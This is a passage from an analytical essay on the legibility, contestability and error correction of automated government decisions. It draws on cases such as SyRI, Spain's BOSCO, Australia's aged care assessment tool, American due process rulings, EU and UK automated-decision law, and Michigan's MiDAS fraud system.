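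A legislature can also enact only part of the model and let the agency publish each new set of weights as a regulation. The statute can fix the model's target, the variables it may not use, a yearly random sample, the largest acceptable gap between groups in wrongful checks, and an expiry date. This keeps the model current and lets elected members decide the questions people are most likely to disagree about. The weights would still come from the data, so each time the agency published a new set, it would have to explain why any criterion that nobody had proposed should count against anyone.

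## Legibility: who can read the basis of a decision

Legibility is the degree to which a given audience can read and understand the basis of a decision. A system that one group reads easily may be unreadable to another. For example, an agency can publish every weight in a model and still leave the people the model scores unable to work out why they are being inspected.

Four audiences most need to understand the basis of a government decision. The affected person needs to see which facts and criteria settled her case. A court or auditor needs enough detail to compare the criteria with the law. The public, which in practice often means journalists and researchers, needs to know what the criteria are and whom they affect. The agency needs to understand its own system, since officials who don't will struggle to defend a decision or notice that it is wrong. Data protection investigators could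 understand the Dutch childcare model, for example, but parents and the officials who handled flagged files could not.

People often confuse legibility with transparency, interpretability and explanation. Transparency means publishing something, such as a statute, source code or model weights. Interpretability means that a competent person can follow how the model gets from a case file to a result. An explanation is an account of a result given afterwards, which need not follow the steps the software took. If Rotterdam had put its 500 decision trees online, the model would have been transparent, but few welfare claimants could have used them. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to do on paper, but the department didn't disclose it in the debt notices. An agency can even explain a model that nobody can follow, by changing the inputs and watching how the output changes.

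The political scientist James Scott used "legibility" for the reverse relationship. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments made their populations legible to officials through permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. A distant office could then tax or conscript people it knew nothing else about. Scott argued that these simplifications left out much of what local people knew. The annual income total in Robodebt is a modern example, because it let Human Services treat Daniel as earning A$650 a fortnight when he never earned that amount.

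### SyRI: a model the court could not check

Legibility in Scott's sense and legibility to citizens came into conflict in a Dutch court case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). SyRI let authorities combine records from different government bodies to detect benefit, allowance and tax fraud. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list people suspected of housing or social security fraud. It reportedly based its risk profiles on people the authorities had already caught. If so, the profiles had a selective-labels problem like Rotterdam's.

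On 5 February 2020 a court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The claimants said that SyRI used data mining and deep learning, while the government said that it only compared existing records for discrepancies. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the judges had to rule without knowing which description was correct.

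Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the authorities needed to hide how the model worked. It also says the secrecy made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge an investigation. Fear that fraudsters will exploit the model is a reason to keep some details off the internet, but a poor reason to withhold them from judges.

The judges held the SyRI legislation unlawful because it let the state link so much personal data without enough openness for anyone, including the residents the tool sorted, to check how it did so. They did not find that SyRI's predictions were inaccurate, and they had no means of testing them.

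### BOSCO: comparing code with the law

Spain's best-known case concerns BOSCO, a hand-coded government program. Electricity companies use it to check whether applicants qualify for the discount that vulnerable households can get on their electricity bills. The company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns one of three results: the person meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked. It gives a reason only in the last case, so someone it wrongly refuses does not learn where the mistake is.

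Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked for the program's documents and source code in 2018. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts upheld the refusal to release the code, but Spain's Supreme Court overturned it on 11 September 2025 (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

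The government had argued that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would help attackers reach personal data. It cited a National Cryptologic Centre report that disclosure makes weaknesses in any program more severe. The judges replied that if a risk common to all programs were enough to justify refusal, nobody could obtain code under the transparency law. They added that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The property argument was weak because the administration had itself written BOSCO to carry out a public duty. The administration could also protect its interests by making Civio sign a confidentiality undertaking.

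The government had offered a functional description, an account in words of what the program does. The Tribunal Supremo held that this was not enough, because the code is meant to translate the legal requirements into computer language, and nobody can check a translation without seeing it. Any error in the translation recurs in every similar case. The judges also distinguished access to code from the duty in European data protection law to explain the logic of an automated decision, which does not automatically require disclosing the code.

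Civio had told the court that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. Civio had reported significant errors as early as 2019, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, six years before it won access to the code. So outsiders can find some mistakes without reading the program, but they cannot tell how many remain.

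A learned model is harder to check against a legal text than a program with written rules. If the decree makes widows eligible and a line of BOSCO's code excludes them, a reader can compare the two and see the error. A learned model's source code mostly contains the fitting procedure, and the criteria are in the weights. A reader could check the weights for a forbidden variable, but could not check whether the model gives new freelancers the weight parliament intended, because parliament never chose one. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law article that starts from BOSCO, argues that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations because they predetermine decisions in the same way. For a learned model, that would make the weights public, but there would be no enacted text to check them against.

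The BOSCO ruling took time to have any effect, and at the end of 2025 Civio still did not have the code. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that Galicia's regional government and transparency commission have refused to release the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. They said that publication would cost them their "return on investment" and cited unspecified security problems. Spain's highest court had rejected a general appeal to security a year earlier, but it held only that transparency may sometimes require releasing the code, so governments can still contest disclosure for each new system.

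### Written rules that few people can read

The conditions for the Spanish discount were public the whole time, in a decree and a ministerial order, but publishing rules does not make them readable. Civio's staff go through Spain's official gazette every day and rewrite what matters in plain language, which readers would not need if they could follow the gazette themselves.

Even careful readers can misunderstand a written rule. A Dutch parent could have studied the act on income-related benefits without discovering the all-or-nothing reading, which came from officials and judges. In Australia, the compliance branch that proposed Robodebt misread a section of the act it worked with. A fair comparison is therefore between a learned model and the rules as people encounter them, including the letter that tells them the result.

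### Two refusal letters

Marta claims her top-up for January, and the office refuses. If it applies the written rule, it might write:

> You received €2,000 in January. Article 4 grants the top-up only for months in which a claimant receives less than €1,200.

If it decides with a learned model instead, it might write:

> Our system gave your claim a risk score of 0.38, and we refuse claims above 0.30. If your average monthly income had been €650 instead of €1,000, we would not have refused your claim.

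The rule letter gives Marta an amount, a month and an article, and she can dispute each of them. If her bank credited the €850 payment on 1 February, she can send her bank statement and argue that she received only €1,150 in January. She can also look up Article 4 and ask a lawyer what "receives" means.

The score letter gives her little to contest, although it looks more helpful because it states what would have changed the result. Her average income was €1,000, so she has no fact to correct, and she can't object that €650 is the wrong limit because no law contains that limit. The advice is also odd, since she would have to earn about a third less to get help.

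The sentence about €650 is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the result to change. Let x be Marta's file, f(x) her score and t the threshold. The office looks for another possible file, x′, that solves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

Here d is a measure of how different two files are. Suppose the model uses two facts, with invented weights:

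z = −2.3 + 0.8 (if self-employment changed in the last 24 months) + 1.0 × (average monthly income in thousands of euros)

Marta's z is −2.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 = −0.5, which gives the score of 0.38. A score of 0.30 corresponds to a z of about −0.85, so her income would have to be about €350 lower to reach it. Her score would be 0.21 if she had not recently changed her self-employment. Each change alone would reverse the refusal, and the choice of d, which nobody enacted either, determines which one she hears about. If d treats €1,000 of income as one unit and the employment change as one unit, the income change is smaller, at 0.35 against 1. If d treats €100 as one unit, the income change counts as 3.5, and the office will write to her about her self-employment instead.

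### What a counterfactual is good for

Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. These explanations are easy to produce, most people understand them, and an office can generate them without explaining the model's internal workings. Supporters hoped the explanations would help people challenge decisions.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are sceptical about that last hope. They distinguish challenging a decision from recourse, which assumes the decision was sound and advises the person on what she could change to get a better result next time. A person who challenges a decision suspects that it was wrong, and the office may prefer that she doesn't find out why. She needs enough information to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the case.

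Advice and grounds for a challenge call for different counterfactuals. Advice should concern something a person can change, such as income, while grounds for a challenge often concern something the person cannot change and the office should not have used, such as ethnicity or sex. If a model would have accepted a claimant had she been a man, she has a strong objection even when a change in income would have counted as smaller. Combinations also matter, because changing sex alone or ethnicity alone may leave the refusal in place while changing both reverses it. With five yes/no features, there are 31 combinations to check. An office that sends a one-sentence explanation can choose a harmless one, a practice that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

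A counterfactual explanation can miss an error almost by chance, depending on which facts it mentions. Suppose the office entered Marta's January income twice, which raised her recorded average to €1,333. If the letter compares €650 with €1,333, she will see the mistake. If it mentions only her self-employment, she won't, even though the explanation is still true. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data on file and asking them to confirm it. This is sensible and inexpensive, but it works only if the office also reveals how it will use the data, which Human Services did not do under Robodebt.

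A person may also need expert knowledge to turn a true counterfactual into an objection. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the link does not fit him. He can argue this only if he knows why the link usually holds.

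Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions, which a case worker would help them choose. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that this would cost money, and they consider only fully automated decisions. When an official uses a score to make the decision, the person would also need to know how the official interpreted it.

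Their criticism of the single letter is convincing, and repeated questions would really help someone who suspects discrimination, but they would help Marta less. She could work out the whole two-variable formula after a few well-chosen questions and still have no argument that income should weigh more or less than it does. She would have to argue that the score is the wrong test altogether, and she could have done that without any explanation.

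### When explanation methods disagree

Other methods divide a score among the facts that produced it so that the office can name the main reasons, but which reasons it names depends on the method.

Suppose a model gives most claims a score of 0.10. It adds 0.30 if the claimant is newly self-employed, has irregular receipts, or both, and another 0.10 if she has recently moved home. Marta meets all three conditions and scores 0.50. An analyst could remove one fact at a time and record how far the score falls. Removing either her new self-employment or her irregular receipts leaves the score at 0.50, because the other still triggers the extra 0.30. Removing the move lowers it to 0.40. The analyst would report that only the move mattered, even though the other two facts together added 0.30.

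A popular alternative, the Shapley value, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. It gives 0.15 each to self-employment and irregular receipts and 0.10 to the move, which now comes last:

| Fact about Marta | Removing one fact at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Newly self-employed | 0 | 0.15 |
| Irregular receipts | 0 | 0.15 |
| Recently moved home | 0.10 | 0.10 |

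Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things about the same model. A claimant who receives one list of reasons has no way of knowing that another method would have produced a different list.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that they often gave conflicting explanations for the same prediction. Data scientists surveyed for the paper tended to settle these conflicts with rules of thumb. An agency whose staff did the same could give two similar claimants different reasons because it had changed the software that writes its letters.

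### Whether an interpretable model closes the gap

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining black-box models. A model like Caf's has 17 variables and published weights, so an inspector can add up the terms and see how much each contributed, without a separate explanation method.

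This closes most of the gap for auditors, courts and the agency's own specialists, who can repeat the arithmetic and look for variables the law forbids. It also helps the public if someone explains it in plain terms. Spanish prisons use a scoring table, the Table of Risk Variables, in decisions on prison leave, and Civio has built a simulator that shows people how it works. But nobody has updated the table since 1993, which shows that making a table readable doesn't ensure that it stays up to date.

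A readable model lets the affected person see what counted in a decision, but not why it should count. Marta could see that recent self-employment added 0.8 to her z. If she asked why it should count against her, the office could only reply that it was associated with overpayments in past files. Had she asked why the income limit was €1,200, the ministry might have given a poor reason, but it would have concerned needs or budgets, and she and her member of parliament could have disputed it. An official could supply the missing reason by adopting the weight and defending it publicly.

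Readable criteria can also give a false impression of a model's effects. After the Dutch benefits office dropped nationality from its childcare model, the scorecard no longer mentioned it, but the model could still use the age of a claimant's citizen service number as a stand-in. Only a count of the people selected could have shown whether foreign parents still faced more checks.

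## Contestability: what a person needs to challenge a decision

A clear refusal letter helps Marta only if someone can act on her objection. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. It depends on four conditions:

1. Notice: the person knows that software made or influenced the decision.
2. Reasons: the person knows which facts and criteria produced the result.
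3. A test of error: there is some fact or legal criterion against which the result can turn out to be wrong.
4. A reviewer with power: someone can replace the result, not just repeat the calculation.

If software had refused Marta's January claim under the monthly rule, she could check the amount in the letter against her bank statement, but she would still need an official or a judge who could order the payment. Being told that software made the decision would matter less here, because she could find the mistake without knowing that. It would matter more if a programmer had coded the wrong date for every claimant.

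Three of the earlier cases fail in different places:

| Case | Notice | Reasons | Test of error | Reviewer with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Claimants did not know that the department averaged their income | Missing from the debt notices | What the person earned each fortnight | A tribunal, one debt at a time |
| Dutch childcare repayments before October 2019 | Parents did not know about the model | Parents could not learn why the office had picked them | Very little, under the all-or-nothing reading | Courts, which accepted that reading |
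| Canadian visitor visa refusals | A government directive requires it | The officer's reasons, which need not mention the sorting | Whether the reasons fit the evidence | The Federal Court, which usually sends the case to another officer |

Robodebt claimants had a good way to check whether a debt was wrong, although the department left them to find the payslips they needed. Dutch parents could appeal without hiring a lawyer but had almost no arguments to make.

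Selection decisions rarely come with a standard for showing that they were wrong. Marta cannot show that an inspector should have left her alone, because no law lists the people an office should check. She can object only if the selection broke some other law, such as the ban on discrimination that the Dutch benefits office violated. Australia's new home care system shows that entitlement decisions may be no easier to contest, even though a law sets out what each person is owed.

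### Australia's aged care assessment tool

On 1 November 2025 Australia started Support at Home, a programme that pays for help with tasks such as showering and dressing so that older people can stay in their homes. An assessor visits or telephones the person and fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide*, the questionnaire covers the person's existing support, health and ability to function. Assessors can add any of 11 clinical tests, such as those for mobility, memory and depression.

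An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels or classes them as ineligible. When the programme began, the levels ran from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* A second algorithm rates how urgently the person needs a place. An official called an assessment delegate issues the decision, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* lists the funding level as an automated decision.

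The algorithm has three layers, which score in turn what the person can do, how well their present support meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar scores. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations that the Rules leave out, according to an official's internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

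The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial in 2023. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts used each person's answers to estimate how much support they would need, so the algorithm seems to have been trained to predict professional opinion rather than what later happened to the person. The article also warns that the errors of the 11 tests compound. If an assessment used three tests that each put 90% of people in the right band, and their errors were independent, all three would be right for only 73% of people. Some of those errors would be too small to change the funding level.

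The algorithm in the aged care assessment system is at least partly a learned model, because part of it is a regression. Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, told parliament "there is no artificial intelligence in our aged care assessment system", which is true if the term means something like a chatbot. Whether the algorithm is called artificial intelligence makes no difference to a person who wants to dispute its result.

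The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department and found some of it sparse. Fewer than 3% of people took the depression test or the two incontinence tests, probably because few met the criteria for them. The review covered only whether the data suited a system that ran alongside human funding decisions, not whether the system was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

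### Removing the assessors' override

In a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the algorithm. In the run-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove that power. Guidance from May 2025 still allowed overrides, but the November 2025 manual forbade them, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. Providers and assessors said they heard of the change only a few days before it took effect.

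Assessors can still set the result aside to recommend short-term care, such as end-of-life support, or a place in a residential home, but for ongoing help at home they have to accept the algorithm's level. The department's briefing notes also rule out exceptions for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though assessors can use culturally appropriate tests.

In Scarr (2026), *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr objected that section 81-10 does not mention overrides and that the ban on them came from departmental guidelines. The department replied, in effect, that a ban was unnecessary because the Aged Care Act requires officials to decide funding levels by the criteria and methods in the Rules. The Rules define who belongs in each level, so an official who chose another level would be breaking the law. The department's reading is the stronger one, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later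 agreed that assessors have no power to replace the result. But it also means that parliament never debated a clause that explicitly removed the power to override.

When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for, department officials said that a delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The algorithm does not use assessors' free-text notes, which only help them draw up a support plan. About 24% of the assessments took place by telephone.

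### What a review can change

The notice of decision gives a summary of the person's needs, the funding level, the budget and the approved services, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025). The person has 28 days to ask the department in writing for a review. But section 81-10 also binds the reviewer, who can correct wrong answers or send the person for a new assessment, after which the algorithm sets the level again.

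This helps someone whose assessor ticked the wrong box, but not someone whose answers were all true. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports a hearing at which Pocock described a constituent with severe visual impairment. The man could reach the toilet because he knew the layout of his house, so the algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and gave him level two. But he could not see dirt, or which medicines he was taking. Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level four, worth about A$13,700 a year more. The man's daughter moved in and used up her leave while he waited for a reassessment.

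This is one senator's account, but it shows how a challenge can fail even when the person is given notice and reasons. The man could walk to the toilet, so his record had no false entry to correct. He had to argue that the questions missed what mattered about him, and no reviewer had the power to act on that argument.

By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives the outcomes of the 606 requests it had finalised:

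| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn by the person | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Of the 224 people who got a ruling on the substance, 59% won some change. Most of those changes presumably came from corrected answers, since reviewers could not depart from the algorithm. That is a high rate of mistakes among people who complained, but it doesn't measure mistakes in other people's assessments. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of the people assessed asked for a review.

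The department later let assessors edit completed assessments, which critics called a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. An assessor who believes a blind man needs level four might then be tempted to record that he cannot reach the toilet. That false answer would make the file less accurate and mislead anyone who later used it to improve the algorithm.

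### Consistency, cost and waiting times

Senator Nita Green explained why the government opposed a general override on 2 July 2026, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). Under the old programme, people with similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Officials estimated that the share of approved packages at the top level was about 20 to 25% nationally and as high as 60% in some states or territories. About A$4 billion sat unspent in people's accounts. The department expected the override bill to add significant costs and about five months to waiting times.

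Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens replied that a higher share in one place does not prove unfairness, because people there may need more care. She is right about the statistic, because Australian assessors, unlike American disability judges, are not assigned cases more or less at random. Sending two assessors to the same people would directly measure inconsistency between assessors.

The argument about cost is stronger. Raising 1,000 people from level two to level four would cost about A$13.7 million a year, enough to pay for about 850 more people at level two. If assessors overrode the algorithm mainly to raise levels, and the budget stayed the same, other people would wait longer. But a fixed result also harms the people it underrates and their families. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool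 among the settings that too often speed up older people's decline.

### The Senate and the Ombudsman

The Senate passed the override bill on the day of that debate. The bill would let assessors depart from the algorithm, require decision notices to explain how the algorithm was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to a new assessment. The governing Labor party voted against it and has enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives. On 18 August the Senate also agreed, without a recorded vote, to a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). By late November a Senate committee's interim report had also called for an override. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, rightly points out that an override would not fix the scoring.

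The government offered a narrower change. In extenuating circumstances, an assessor will be able to refer a case to the System Governor (the Act's title for the head of the department), who can adjust the result.

The Ombudsman published his investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public could not learn how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two Robodebt recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. He called the tool a "technological black box", while the official who wrote the 2025 email had said that it was not a black-box model and that outside experts could examine it. Both can be right, because a specialist could follow the equations but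 the department had not published them. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether experts could use it to reproduce results.

He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool. At a Senate hearing around the start of June, the department's secretary could not confirm that independent clinicians had validated the final version. So nobody outside the department knows the error rate, and the department may not know it either.

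The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this. It expects the route for exceptional cases to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The new route's usefulness will depend on who can start it, and the blind man would need an assessor willing to pass his case up. The AAP report by Brown quotes the Older Persons Advocacy Network's concern that the ways to appeal still need clarifying.

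### American due process cases

American courts have dealt with similar systems under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes away something the law has given them.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the way Idaho set their yearly care budgets under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state calculated each budget with a regression formula, and in 2011 many budgets fell. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order restoring the earlier budgets, because the notices did not adequately explain the cuts.

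In 2016 the trial judge went further and found the formula itself unconstitutionally arbitrary, partly because it rested on unreliable data and the state did not test it regularly. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the claimants, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors before fitting the formula. The judge also held that people who could not manage an appeal alone needed suitable help. The ruling took four years and the work of outside experts, and no claimant could have found the data problem from a budget letter.

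The Arkansas home care system, which a judge barred in 2018 for lack of public comment, was also hard to contest. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had 56 hours of help a week until the new algorithm cut them to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not change the result. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain why people were losing hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software contained two mistakes, one in how it handled diabetes and one in how it coded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy mistake affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Both mistakes came to light through litigation, which gave the claimants' lawyers the power to question the people who had built the system.

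The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a statistical model, run by the software company SAS, that compared their pupils' test results with the results it predicted from earlier tests. The district used the ratings in deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated its programs as trade secrets, so teachers could not check the calculation. The district also would not promptly correct a single teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

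In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. He accepted that SAS was entitled to keep its secrets, but he said this did not entitle the district to dismiss people on scores nobody could verify. The case settled that autumn, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently check them.

The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too imprecise to use, since the constitution lets a government use crude measures as long as they are rational. Due process therefore gave a teacher the right to check the arithmetic, but not to show that she taught well despite the score. The visually impaired man in Australia would have the same difficulty, because the algorithm probably made no arithmetic error.

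### European rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the automation, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Government decisions usually rely on the exception for laws, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's means of challenging a decision depend partly on what the national legislature wrote.

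A separate article requires organisations that make such decisions to say so and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. Its 2023 Schufa ruling treats some credit scores as automated decisions. This closed a gap that could leave a borrower without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the credit agency said it had made no decision.

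In February 2025 the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessor. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had produced the result. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Under this ruling, the Houston district could not have relied on SAS's secrecy in the same way.

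Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A person can ask for an explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with serious effects, and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and several used in migration. Most of the Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the requirements for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then, because the right covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk. The right also does not include a power to have the decision changed.

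European law is therefore strongest on notice and reasons, and it often provides a reviewer, but it does not provide a standard for judging whether a decision is wrong. If a statute awarded care by score, as Australia's Rules do, the human reviewer would have to apply the same statute. A European claimant could correct her data, but to go further she would have to show that the law's safeguards were inadequate or that the score discriminated against her.

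### The UK and decisions with a human signature

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles allow solely automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

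These safeguards apply only if the decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". An official who signs without looking does not meet that standard. A delegate in the Australian system, who may only check that the form is complete, probably would not either, so the claimant would probably have the rights. But at the Department for Work and Pensions, employees decide on the Universal Credit advance requests that its model flags as risky. A claimant whose request is refused this way probably has no rights under Article 22C, even if the employee would have paid the money had the model not flagged the request.

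The claimant also has trouble finding out whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, because only the department knows how its staff spend their time on each case. Suppose an official handles 60 flagged requests in a seven-hour day, which leaves seven minutes for each. That may be enough time to read a form and notice an obvious mistake, but not to make inquiries. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could settle whether such a short review qualifies. UK courts can take the Schufa ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

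### Australia's proposed safeguards law

Australia has no general law of this kind, although the government accepted the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation for one in 2023. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and offer a fast review. She argues that the government changed the aged care system only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and that the change covers only "clearly incorrect" results in one programme.

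An override for every high-risk decision would go further than Article 22C, because it would apply even when an official had already been involved. It would also face the objections about cost and uneven treatment that the government raised over aged care. The bill's supporters accept that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes disability and older people's organisations that support safeguards, partly because the National Disability Insurance Scheme is introducing automated tools to decide who gets support and how much.

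Notice is the easiest of the four conditions to meet, but Australian agencies already often fail to meet it. *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that they were not transparent about how they did so.

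## Error correction: how mistakes are found and undone

A successful appeal normally corrects one decision. To correct a system, someone has to find the cause of the mistake, stop it, and undo its effects on everyone, including people who never complained. An agency can correct individual decisions without correcting the system, as Human Services did when it obeyed tribunal rulings on individual Robodebts but kept averaging other people's income.

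Replacing written rules with learned judgment seems to make an agency's errors harder to correct. A mistaken rule affects everyone in the same position alike, so one test case can expose the mistake for all of them. A learned model's mistakes are scattered among people with little in common, so the pattern appears only when someone counts the errors across many cases.

### Noticing an error and undoing it

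One test case is enough to correct a written rule only if the people who can change the rule act on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for more than two years after its first clear defeat in a tribunal, and Dutch courts repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the childcare benefit law, under which parents who had not paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole benefit.

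Scattered errors can be measured. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 4% of claims from employees and 8% from freelancers. A freelancer could not discover this from her own refusal letter, but if specialists fully checked about 550 randomly drawn claims from each group, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Caf's yearly random checks could support such a comparison, and the random group in Sweden's data did.

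Written rules have a clearer advantage in undoing errors. After a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, the agency can run every old case through the new version and list the people whose results change. A random check of a model may show that it wrongly refused about 800 of 10,000 freelancers, but not which 800. Refitting the model would only produce new scores with their own mistakes, so the agency would have to investigate every refusal.

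Rerunning old cases works only if the records contain the facts that the law asks about. In several hand-coded failures they did not.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that it had not collected fraud penalties for over three years (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). According to Justia's summary of a later court case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency began in 2011 to develop software that would decide as much of the claims process as possible. This software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), made fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

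MiDAS was hand-coded. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described its "logic trees". When an employer's wage report did not match a person's claim, the software sent the person a questionnaire. If the person did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect.

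MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, so many of its questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits and no longer opened their online accounts. Sometimes it failed to send the questionnaire, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the system had no other way of telling people about it. State law offered several levels of appeal, but a finding became final unless the person asked for a new decision within 30 days, according to a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and an unopened message is not evidence of that intent.

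The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. When claimants began to challenge them, Carr writes, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the accusations.

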